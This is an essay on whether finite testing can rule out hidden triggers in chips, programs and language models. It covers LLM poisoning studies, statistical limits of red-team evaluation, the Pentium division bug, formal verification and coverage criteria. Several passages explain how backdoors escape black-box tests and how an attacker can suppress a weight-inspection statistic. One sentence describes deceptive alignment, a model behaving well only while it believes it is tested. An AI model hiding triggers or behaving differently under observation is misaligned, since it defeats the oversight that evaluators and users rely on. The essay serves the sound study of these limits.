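# Can finite testing rule out hidden triggers? How far the impossibility argument reaches

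## The argument and what it assumes

A hidden trigger is an input, or a property of inputs, that switches a system from normal behaviour to different, usually harmful, behaviour. The system can be a computer program, a chip, or a machine-learning model such as the ones behind chatbots. People who buy, certify or regulate these systems judge them mostly by testing, which means supplying inputs and comparing the outputs with what the system should do. If a chatbot misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase, and no tester tries that phrase, the chatbot passes. No finite set of tests covers every phrase, so it seems to follow that testing can never rule out a hidden trigger.

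That conclusion holds under some assumptions and fails under others. It also depends a good deal on what "rule out" means.

### Triggers, planted and accidental

The payload is what the system does once the trigger is present. A backdoor is a trigger and its payload built into a system. Engineers call a backdoor in a chip a hardware trojan. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has a narrower term for triggers in machine learning, *backdoor pattern*. This is a change to a data sample that sets off behaviour an adversary chose, such as a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output the label the adversary chose.

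*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger for a denial-of-service backdoor in a language model, but 100 were not. The same number was enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

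Triggers can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers had chosen the recipes, but nobody had trained the model to misbehave in conversations about fishing trips.

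The recipes were an artificial set-up, but released models show milder cases of the same thing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question set off a habit of contradicting the user. Murray, Qi and colleagues could trace similar failures in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all its training data, to accidental patterns in that data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) calls such weaknesses in models that process program code "natural backdoors". *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues) describes triggers, such as a stated year, that a model acquires by generalising from its training examples.

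An accidental trigger is usually connected to the training data, so a tester who knows the data, or guesses well, has a place to start. But an attacker can choose an arbitrary trigger that gives the tester no such starting point.

### The argument

A black-box test supplies an input and shows the tester only the output. Suppose a tester runs m such tests and the system passes them all. The argument then needs three premises:

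1. The tester learns about the system only from black-box tests.
2. There are more possible inputs than tests.
3. For all the tester knows, the system could compute any function from inputs to outputs.

Let f be the system's function, and let x* be any input the tester did not try. Let g be a second function that agrees with f everywhere except at x*, where it does something harmful. By the third premise, the system's function could instead be g. But g gives the same m results as f, so any verdict the tester draws from the results must be the same for both. If f has no trigger, the verdict "no trigger" is true of f and false of g, so no method of interpreting the results can be right about both.

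Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. As long as f and g give the same answers, the tester chooses the same next test for both, and so never reaches x*. Choosing tests at random can find the trigger only by luck. If there are N possible inputs, any random strategy of m tests has at least one input that it reaches with probability at most m/N, and an attacker can put the trigger there.

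The argument assumes that the tester recognises every harmful output, which favours the tester. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats safety as a statement about every input and every number of steps. One finite run can refute that statement by producing a harmful output, but no list of passed tests can establish it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about program bugs in 1970. The number of steps matters in practice because, for a system with a memory or a clock, the input includes everything that has happened so far, and the trigger can be the ten-thousandth request or a date.

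*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model's aims. Two hypotheses about these aims can predict identical behaviour in every evaluation but different behaviour outside it. Better test design doesn't remove the problem as long as the tests are finite and behaviour is the only evidence.

None of the premises holds in every case. The second fails for small systems. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has 2^32 possible inputs, and at a million tests a second an engineer can try them all in about 72 minutes. (With two 32-bit numbers it would take some 585,000 years.) The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the least realistic. If a tester knows that a system computes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, then d + 1 tests at different points fix its value everywhere, which rules out g. Chips and neural networks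 are less regular than polynomials, but they aren't functions drawn at random from the set of all functions either. The strength of the argument in a given case depends on how much the tester knows about how the system was made, and how much an attacker could have interfered with it.

### Counting triggers and sampling them

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^4 = 10^20 possible four-token triggers. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take 10^14 seconds, or about three million years. A vocabulary of 100,000 is realistic, since the models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) have between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens. At the same rate, the search would take roughly 185,000 years for the smallest of these vocabularies and 17 million for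 the largest.

The three-million-year figure assumes that the tester doesn't know which strings are more plausible and tries one candidate per query. Neither has to be true. At a million queries a second, a tester could try the 1,000 likeliest triggers in a thousandth of a second. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, a prompt of 100,000 tokens can hold almost 100,000 overlapping four-token candidates, and a million such prompts a second would cover the whole set in about 32 years. That is still too long for a practical test, and a fifth token in the trigger would undo the gain, but it shows that the figure depends heavily on assumptions about the trigger.

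Most testers don't enumerate anything. They draw a sample. The test distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in testing, and the deployment distribution describes how often it occurs in real use. Write ε, the trigger probability, for the chance that one input drawn from the test distribution contains the trigger. One test misses with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss with probability

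(1 − ε)^m.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for test sets of various sizes. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.) In the table below, the smallest size, 520 prompts, is that of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examines. Kaur's figures are for harmful outputs, so they apply directly to a trigger that always produces its payload.

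| Trigger probability ε | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

*Chance that every test misses the trigger*

To find a trigger of probability 0.001 with 95% certainty, a tester needs enough tests, m, for (1 − 0.001)^m to fall to 0.05. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives 2,996 tests, and Kaur gives 2,995. The figures differ only because Srivastava uses the approximation m = ln(20)/ε, where ε is the trigger's probability, and Kaur uses the exact formula. The number of tests grows as 1/ε, so a trigger ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

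Detecting a payload that appears only some of the time takes even more tests. The fishing question above produced a misaligned answer in 8.7% of samples. If a trigger with ε = 0.001 worked at that rate, the chance of seeing a failure in one test would be 0.000087, and meeting the 95% standard would take about 34,400 tests.

The same formula can be used in reverse to bound the failure rate when m tests produce no failures. If the true rate were above roughly 3/m, a clean run that long would occur less than 5% of the time, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it came into wide use through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a series of operations without a complication as proof that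 the technique is safe. For zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur's exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174.

The tests have to be independent, and prompts that come from a few templates are not. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each family. This reduces the effective number of tests by a factor of 3.4, so 520 prompts count as roughly 150 independent ones.

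The other, more serious catch is that the bound applies only to the test distribution. Kaur shows that if testers almost never sample the harmful region and users almost always enter it, a clean test result places no limit on the failure rate in use. To extend the bound to use, a tester needs a further assumption that links the two distributions. Kaur also measured the textual similarity between test prompts and real queries. Prompts within the public test sets scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against about 9,000 real user queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, so it doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble what attackers send.

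### Srivastava's two bounds

In a February 2026 paper, Srivastava proves theorems about this gap between testing and use. In the theorems, ε is an upper limit on the chance that a test input contains the trigger, and δ is a lower limit on the same chance for an input from the deployment distribution. Each output has a loss from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). L is the average loss on trigger inputs minus the average loss on all others. The deployment risk is the average loss in use, so a system with the trigger has a deployment risk at least δL higher than a clean one. The evaluator runs m tests and then estimates the deployment risk.

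If the evaluator draws the tests at random from the test distribution, Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation there is a system on which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a clean system with one that is identical except on trigger inputs. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test includes a trigger input, so the evaluator sees the same results from both systems. Their true risks differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. An evaluator who cannot distinguish the systems makes this error half the time, and half of δL/2 gives the factor of a quarter.

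Suppose L = 1 and a trigger appears in one test in a thousand (ε = 0.001) but in half of all real uses. With 100 tests, the expected error in distinguishing a risk of 0 from a risk of 0.5 is at least 0.11. With 2,996 tests, this lower bound falls to about 0.006. The bound therefore matters when the number of tests is small relative to 1/ε, and it weakens once the tester has sampled enough to encounter the trigger.

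An adaptive evaluator, who picks each input freely in the light of all earlier answers, might hope to do better. For this case Srivastava builds a trigger set designed to defeat cleverness. A hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, defines the set: an input is a trigger if its number falls below ε. Earlier answers carry no information about the next input, so every query hits with probability ε however the evaluator chooses it, and m queries hit with probability at most mε. The expected error in the worst case is at least

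(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers this comes to 0.000225, about five hundred times less than the bound for random tests. The adaptive bound contains ε where the other has δ, and the reason is more interesting than the number. If the trigger set is random to everyone, it is random to the users too. Whatever inputs they send, whether in snow or sunshine, in English or in Dutch, on average a fraction ε of them will be triggers. The trigger is then as rare in use as it was in testing, and an evaluator who simply reports "no extra risk" is wrong by only εL on average. The theorem leaves the tester unable to find the trigger and, for the same reason, leaves everyone else unlikely to run into it. (One failure in a thousand can still be far too many, if each failure is a catastrophe.)

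δ can be much larger than ε only if something connects the inputs in use with the trigger. Either a person who knows the trigger sends it on purpose, or the inputs shift between testing and use. In the first case, cryptography can hide the trigger from any tester with realistic computing power. Srivastava gives an example of the second, in which the makers of a self-driving car test it on a data set with hardly any snow, but its owner lives where it snows all winter, so δ is close to 1 for that owner.

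These two cases call for different responses. A tester who thinks of snow can test in snow, and then the adaptive bound, which assumes a patternless trigger set, no longer applies. Murray and colleagues' search tool works on this principle. It writes prompts with various attributes, such as "in Russian" or "about cars", scores the answers, and favours the attributes that came up in bad ones. In its typical configuration it makes at most about 108,000 queries per search, far fewer than 10^20, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Of the 75 prompts it returned in a search for wrongful contradiction in Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% produced the fault. By its nature, the tool finds triggers that have some pattern and failures that persist when the wording changes slightly.

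Kaur makes a similar point in terms of evidence. In an example with invented percentages, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, that failure is as informative as a clean run of about 4,400 random prompts, where one prompt in a thousand would expose an unsafe model. To measure the 90%, an evaluator needs a model known to have the fault in question, and no such model exists for a trigger that nobody has imagined.

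Srivastava says explicitly that the theorems concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. The theorems also assume that the clean and the triggered system behave identically on every input without the trigger. Real backdoors may also change behavior on some of those inputs, and testers can detect such changes.

### What "rule out" can mean

A person who asks whether testing has ruled out a trigger may want to be certain that no input sets off a payload. Wherever the argument's three premises hold, no number of tests can provide that certainty unless they cover every input.

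Or the person may want a failure rate, for instance that fewer than one input in a thousand from the tested distribution leads to harm. The impossibility argument doesn't rule this out. Black-box testing can support an upper bound of ε on the failure rate after about 3/ε clean tests, so the remaining difficulty is the number of tests. For a rate of one in 100,000, Kaur's figure is 299,572 tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact form of the interval behind the rule of three to bound the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. It notes that the bounds hold only up to the chosen confidence level, and that the lower bound tends to be zero for rare harms. A clean run therefore can't distinguish a harmless system from a rarely harmful one, and supports only the claim that the rate isn't high.

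Finally, the person may want a guarantee against an adversary, someone who chose the trigger knowing how the tests would go and who will also choose when to use it. The argument denies this as firmly as it denies certainty, and here the denial hurts more. A failure rate is an average over inputs that arrive without malice. An attacker who holds the trigger makes δ whatever they like, and a bound of one in a million under the test distribution gives no protection against a person who sends the millionth input every time. (In the scenario that alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, the adversary is the model itself, which behaves well for as long as it takes itself to be under test.)

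Much of the disagreement about testing comes from confusing different kinds of claims. Testing cannot rule out a backdoor if the claim is about certainty or adversaries, but it can show that a system is reliable if the claim is about its failure rate on inputs like the ones in the test.

### Three ways out

Anyone who needs more than a failure rate must either give up one of the argument's premises or stop requiring a system without triggers.

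One way to block the argument is to restrict what the system can be, so that the step from f to g is no longer valid. A mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification does this for every input at once. A coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of a program or circuit a set of tests must exercise, is a weaker version of this approach. It uses the system's structure to choose the tests, but a part can work on the inputs that exercised it and fail on others.

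An inspector can also use white-box methods, which examine the system's code, circuit, weights or internal activity. If the inspector has a clean reference, meaning a trusted original of the chip design, chip or model, the task is to find the differences. Without one, the inspector can attempt trigger reconstruction, which means working backwards from a model to an input that sets off its payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was made from. Without running the suspect model, the method often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of the whole vocabulary. This shrinks the search that would have taken millions of years. But the paper also reports that an attacker who knows which statistic the inspector computes can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

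Inspecting a system's internals also has theoretical limits. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider AI agents that consist of a language model with access to a general-purpose computer. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even for an inspector who has the agent's full description. These are worst-case results, and many particular agents may be easy to check. Undetectable backdoors are a sharper obstacle, because observers with a specified kind of access and computing power provably cannot distinguish a system that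 contains one from a clean system. For some constructions, that access includes the weights.

The last way is to use the system so that the trigger does not matter. An operator can alter inputs before they reach the system, compare the outputs of several independently made systems, or withhold the permissions that a payload would need. The operator can also use run-time detection, which checks whether each input is a trigger instead of whether the system contains one. This does not require searching 10^20 strings in advance, because an attacker who wants the payload has to send the trigger.

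## The Pentium division error: proof in place of testing

Dijkstra (1970) asked in *Notes on Structured Programming* how anyone could know that the multiplier in his university's computer worked. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, so it had to get 2^54 (about 18 million billion) different multiplications right. Each one took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

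The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications over its lifetime. But nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed it to get all of them right, and a sample of test cases could miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra saw no way round this as long as the circuit remained a black box. He thought the only hope was to look inside, "taking the structure of the mechanism into account". His best-known remark, that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!", is a corollary to this passage. He meant it as an argument for proofs, though it sounds hopeless when quoted alone.

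In January 1995 Intel took a charge of $475 million because of a division circuit with a rare fault that its tests had missed.

### Five wrong cells

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, divides much as people do on paper. At each step it picks the next digit of the answer, subtracts that multiple of the divisor, and continues with the remainder. To be faster than its predecessor, the 486, it works in base 4 and looks up each digit in a table of 2,048 cells, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to select the cell. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and a negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large.

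Edelman (1997) sets out the limits of this tolerance in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. Write d for the divisor and p for the current remainder. If the table supplies the digit q, the next remainder is 4(p − qd), and the method works as long as every remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Suppose p is just under 8d/3. With q = 2, the next remainder is just under 4(8/3 − 2)d = 8d/3, which is in range. With q = 0, it is nearly four times the limit, and no later digit can correct the answer.

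Five cells in the Pentium's division table held 0 instead of 2. Ken Shirriff, who read the table off the chip with a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), counted 16 missing entries, but the other 11 have no effect. Intel blamed a script that left out some entries when copying the table. Shirriff doesn't believe this, because the missing entries match a mathematical mistake. The designers put 0 in the cells that no division should reach, and they seem to have used the wrong line as the boundary of that region.

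This error fits the definition of a trigger, even though nobody planted it. The divider gives wrong answers only for certain pairs of numbers. In the worst known case, 4195835 ÷ 3145727, the chip returns 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Five of the 2,048 cells are bad, but only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong. Edelman proves that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell just below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10 of its binary form. The divisor must also start with one of the five bit patterns that lead to the bad columns. About one random divisor in 200 meets both conditions, and even those divisors give the right answer for most dividends.

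### How Nicely found the error

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he spread the work over several computers. As checks, his program recalculated values that others had published and computed the sums of reciprocals by two methods.

He added a Pentium in March 1994. In June a count of primes did not match the published figure, and he spent the summer searching his own code. He found a fault in his compiler, fixed it, and started again. On 4 October he noticed that the Pentium and a 486 gave sums of reciprocals that differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the discrepancy to one pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1/824633702441 wrong. He still had to rule out the compiler, the motherboard and the data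 bus, and he made the last of these checks on a display machine in an office supply store. Intel's technical support had no explanation, so on 30 October he e-mailed a dozen journalists, authors and magazines.

Intel had found the error through its own testing that summer and was preparing a corrected chip. In December, after weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace every faulty processor.

Nicely was not testing the Pentium when he found the error. He caught it because he could compare the chip's results with those from older machines and a second method. By his account, roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing the error.

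### Why the tests missed it

Intel put the chance that a random division triggers the error at one in 8.77 billion. By the rule from the previous section, a tester needs about 26 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding it. A finished chip can do these in less than four hours of division time, since *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) puts nine billion divisions at 75 minutes. After Nicely's message spread, a programmer named Andreas Kaiser had a Pentium compute about 25 billion random reciprocals. According to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, this took a day and produced 23 failures.

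Before manufacture, however, engineers can test only a simulation. For a much later Intel processor, the Core i7, a simulation of the full chip ran at two or three cycles a second, while the chip itself runs at 2.66 billion. All the simulation on Intel's server farm before the first chips arrived covered only as many cycles as one real processor runs in a few minutes. The Pentium's figures will have been different, and simulating the divider alone is faster. Still, an error that takes hours to find on a real chip can easily escape simulation.

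Pratt explains that choosing operands to drive the divider into each table cell in turn would also have missed the error. The designers believed that no division could reach the five cells, so they would not have written tests for them. A test plan based on the design repeats the designers' mistakes about it, and code coverage has the same weakness. Pratt thinks random operands would have had a better chance of finding the error.

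Other targeted tests do work. The numerical analyst William Kahan wrote a tester that picks operands on and near the boundaries between regions of the table, and Edelman says it can catch the error directly. Coe, a chip designer, studied the bit patterns of Kaiser's 23 failures and inferred how the divider worked. He used this model to predict that 4195835 ÷ 3145727 would fail badly. He had no Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and confirmed the error on the Windows calculator.

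The error's importance depended on which numbers people divided. Pratt took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. This is more than 20 million times the rate for random operands.

Intel and IBM (which sold a competing processor) disagreed about how often the error would occur in ordinary use. Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would meet it once in 27,000 years, and IBM said once in 24 days. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives the assumptions behind both figures. IBM put the chance of an error per division at about one in 100 million, some 90 times Intel's figure. Most of the gap, however, came from IBM assuming 4.2 million divisions a day where Intel assumed 1,000. Gwennap objects that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions,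 and sides with Intel, as do Nicely and Shirriff. They are probably right about the average user, but a failure rate for random operands could not have settled the question.

### Covering every input without running any

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a design meets a written specification on every permitted input. A small circuit with three input bits, a, b and c, shows how this is possible. It should output b if a is 1 and c otherwise. An engineer builds it from four gates. One AND gate combines a with b, an inverter turns a into "not a", a second AND gate combines "not a" with c, and an OR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates.

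A symbolic simulation puts the letters a, b and c on the input wires, where an ordinary test would put zeros and ones. The first AND gate then produces the formula "a and b", the second produces "not a and c", and the output of the whole circuit is "(a and b) or (not a and c)". A program compares this with the specification, "if a then b, else c", and finds that the two formulas are equivalent. This proves the circuit correct for all eight inputs without running any of them.

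Eight inputs are easy to test, but if b and c are 64-bit numbers, the circuit has 129 input bits and 2^129 possible inputs. The proof is still only 64 copies of the same small comparison. Suppose someone adds a trigger that flips the lowest output bit whenever b equals a secret number. A random test has a 1 in 2^64 chance of activating it. Symbolic simulation always detects it, because the circuit's formula for the lowest output bit now depends on all 64 bits of b, while the specification's formula depends on only one. The program can also produce an input on which the two formulas differ, and in that input b is the secret number.

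The impossibility argument requires that, as far as the tester knows, the system could compute any function. Here the engineer has the circuit and derives its function from the gates, which rules out any other function g.

The formulas can become enormous. Intel's tools store them as binary decision diagrams. Once the order of the variables is fixed, two formulas for the same function have the same diagram. The diagrams stay manageable for many circuits, but for multiplication and division the engineers have to break the calculation into stages and prove each one separately. For the Pentium, the natural stage is a single step of the division. If every step that starts with a remainder between −8d/3 and 8d/3 also ends with a remainder in that range, then by induction the whole division is correct. An attempt to prove this fails at the five bad cells, however unlikely a random division is to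 reach them.

Edelman describes a checker by Randal Bryant that uses decision diagrams to test such a table against its bounds. The checker must be given the correct set of unreachable cells, or it may reject a good table. Intel's correction removed much of this problem. Shirriff found that Intel had filled all the unused cells with 2 instead of repairing only five of them, so the exact edge of the reachable region no longer mattered. The new table also needed about a third fewer terms.

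Pratt warns that a proof checked only by hand can be worse than none, because it makes people feel that a machine-checked proof would add little.

### What Intel proved and what still went wrong

Intel made its first concerted effort to verify floating-point arithmetic with the Pentium's successor, the Pentium Pro. For years the company used proof to supplement ordinary testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes a project that made proof the main method for the Core i7's entire execution cluster, which carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. Just one of these instructions, with two 80-bit operands, has 2^160 possible inputs. The team dropped coverage-driven testing for the cluster, though it kept some simpler tests early in the project. The work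 took about twenty person-years, comparable to or slightly more than the effort for a cluster that relied on testing. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) calls such verification standard practice in virtually all of Intel's Core projects over the preceding two decades.

Three errors in the execution cluster still reached the manufactured chip, the lowest number for any cluster. Tests of the full chip design had caught two more before manufacture. For two of the five, the team simply hadn't finished the relevant proof in time. The other three came from wrong specifications:

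- The specification of one store instruction treated a condition as irrelevant when it wasn't.
- The cluster correctly followed a protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself produced the wrong result.
- The design and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project, and both missed the same intended change.

In the last case, the circuit matched its specification, but both contained the same mistake, as had happened with the Pentium's table and the check on it. An ordinary test found the error because it compared the chip's behaviour with a separate model.

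A proof therefore needs a complete specification, and writing one is much of the work. The informal description of the processor's instructions alone fills two volumes. The proofs also rest on assumptions about what the rest of the chip will send to the cluster. Although proof had replaced testing for the cluster itself, Kaivola and colleagues still used testing to check these assumptions. They turned them into automatic checks, ran them during simulations of the whole chip, and found that many needed correcting.

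The design must also be tractable, meaning that the tools can finish the proof with the available computing power and human effort. Direct symbolic simulation was enough for most of the Core i7's internal instructions. Others, including floating-point addition, multiplication and division, needed extra techniques, such as splitting the problem into cases or stages. The team could also reuse a lot of work from earlier projects.

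Finally, the physical chip has to match the verified model. Intel uses further proofs to connect the design code to the circuit diagrams, but electrical effects can still make the chip behave differently. Some early 386 processors multiplied wrongly at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds because the layout left too little electrical margin. A proof about the logic would not have revealed this fault, nor would it cover changes made to a chip after the design is finished.

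### Neural networks

A trained neural network is also a fixed calculation, so in principle the same approach applies. Researchers have held an annual competition for verification tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verifying neural networks an open problem. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. In a typical task, the tool must determine whether any small change to the pixels of one picture of a handwritten digit, up to a stated size, can change the label.

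Most of the leading tools work with bounds. If every pixel lies in a known range, so does the output of each neuron in the first layer, and the tool carries these ranges forward to the last layer. If the bounds show that the correct label always scores highest, the tool has proved the property. The ranges tend to be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, for instance, simple interval arithmetic allows x − x to be anything from −1 to 1. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

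Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of tasks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One of the largest networks in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Its standard form has about 138 million parameters, about 1% as many as the 13-billion-parameter language model in the poisoning experiments described earlier. Even this comparison overstates what the tools can do, because a proof that holds in a small neighbourhood of one picture leaves out nearly all the network's possible inputs.

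Here too, the model differs from the machine, because many of the tools assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. A result very close to a boundary can change with the software that runs the network, and the organisers revised their rules in 2026 to deal with such cases. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, so they evidently don't assume the verifiers are correct.

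None of these tasks directly addresses whether a network has a hidden trigger. Pham and Sun (2022) take up that question for small classifiers of handwritten digits in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*. They first had to define exactly what they wanted to exclude. They define a trigger as a patch of a given size that an attacker pastes into the same position in every image. It counts as a backdoor if it makes the network assign a label the attacker has chosen to at least a stated share of images, say 90%.

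Their method draws five images at random and considers every position for the patch. For each image, it uses the network's weights to work out a condition that the patch's pixels must satisfy to produce the attacker's label. If the five conditions contradict one another at every position, no patch works on all five images, and the draw counts as clean. A patch that worked on 90% of images would work on all five with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%, so at most 41% of draws could be clean. When enough draws are clean, a statistical test rules out the backdoor, with an error probability that the user sets in advance. For one network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, this took between 95 and 188 draws, depending on the label.

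The method uses proof for the triggers and sampling for the ordinary images. A greyscale patch of three by three pixels can take 256^9 forms, or about 5 × 10^21, which is more than the number of four-token triggers in the previous section. The attacker can choose any form of the patch, so the proof covers all of them at once. Sampling is enough for the ordinary images because the definition requires only an average over them.

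Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks in this way. In some supposedly clean networks, they instead found patches that worked reasonably often, although nobody had planted them. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that vary from image to image, which they expect to be much harder to exclude.

A proof that a language model never does anything harmful on any prompt would need an input condition and an output condition. The input condition is easy to write down, since it covers every string of tokens up to some length. The output condition is much harder. A divider's specification gives the correct answer to every division problem, and the image tasks require only that the label stay the same. No comparable formula separates harmful text from harmless text, because the same instructions can be harmful in one conversation and useful in another. A developer could use a second model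 as the judge, but the proof would then cover only the judge's verdicts, and the judge may have errors or triggers of its own.

Narrower properties do have specifications, such as "the model never outputs this password" or "the model never calls the delete command". A proof of either would cover every trigger with that payload, including triggers nobody had thought of. The obstacle to proving these properties is the size of the calculation, which is vastly larger than anything in Pham and Sun's experiments. Such proofs would also protect only against payloads that somebody has thought to write down.

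## Flight software: what coverage and failure-free hours can show

Aviation authorities can approve flight software without a proof like Intel's or a measured failure rate. Under the standard DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced, developers write tests from the program's requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that this measurement is necessary because tests based on requirements can't confirm that a program does only what the requirements describe. Code that no test has exercised may have a function that nobody wrote down.

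### Coverage

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the program at least once. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. Path coverage requires the tests to follow every possible route through the program. This is rarely practical, because 20 decisions in a row allow 2^20 routes, about a million, and loops can add many more.

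Suppose a program takes a 32-bit whole number x and misbehaves only if x equals 73519. A random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of finding the fault. But if the program contains the line "if x = 73519", a coverage tool will show after any ordinary set of tests that this decision has never been true. An engineer can then read the number from the line instead of guessing it, because the engineer is no longer treating the program as a black box.

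Many decisions combine several conditions, and branch coverage can miss mistakes in the combination. Branch coverage of the decision "A or B" requires only one test where A alone is true and one where neither is. Those tests would give the same results if the programmer had left out B. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178B therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For "A or B", this takes a third test, where only B is true.

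A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2^n. For 36 conditions, that is 37 tests versus 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five avionics units that found two decisions with 36 or more conditions.

MC/DC still leaves gaps. The three tests for "A or B" don't include the case where both are true. If the programmer wrote "A or B, but not both" by mistake, the faulty program would pass the same three tests, and they would also satisfy MC/DC for that program. Only the combination of A and B triggers the fault, so the tests would miss it despite full coverage.

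If the trigger isn't in a decision, coverage doesn't show whether the tests have exercised it. Suppose the program looks up its output for input x in a table of 100,000 entries, and entry 73519 is wrong. A single test with x = 5 executes the only statement and follows the only path, and there are no decisions to cover, so the program reaches 100% on every criterion. The Pentium's division table had a fault of this kind.

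An attacker can also hide the trigger in arithmetic, for instance by adding 0^((x − 73519)²) to the correct output. Most programming languages evaluate 0^0 as 1, so this term is 1 when x is 73519 and 0 for every other whole number. An engineer who reads the line may find it strange, but the coverage figures won't flag it.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what a criterion for choosing tests would need for passed tests to prove a program correct. They called a criterion valid if, for every fault, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals that fault. They called it reliable if a program either passes every test set that meets it or fails every one. A tester could meet statement coverage of the table program with x = 73519, which reveals the fault, or with x = 5, which doesn't, so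 the criterion is valid but not reliable.

Every program has a finite set of tests that is certain to reveal any fault, since one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can find such a set for every program. A method that guarantees correctness from finitely many tests must therefore restrict the programs it applies to.

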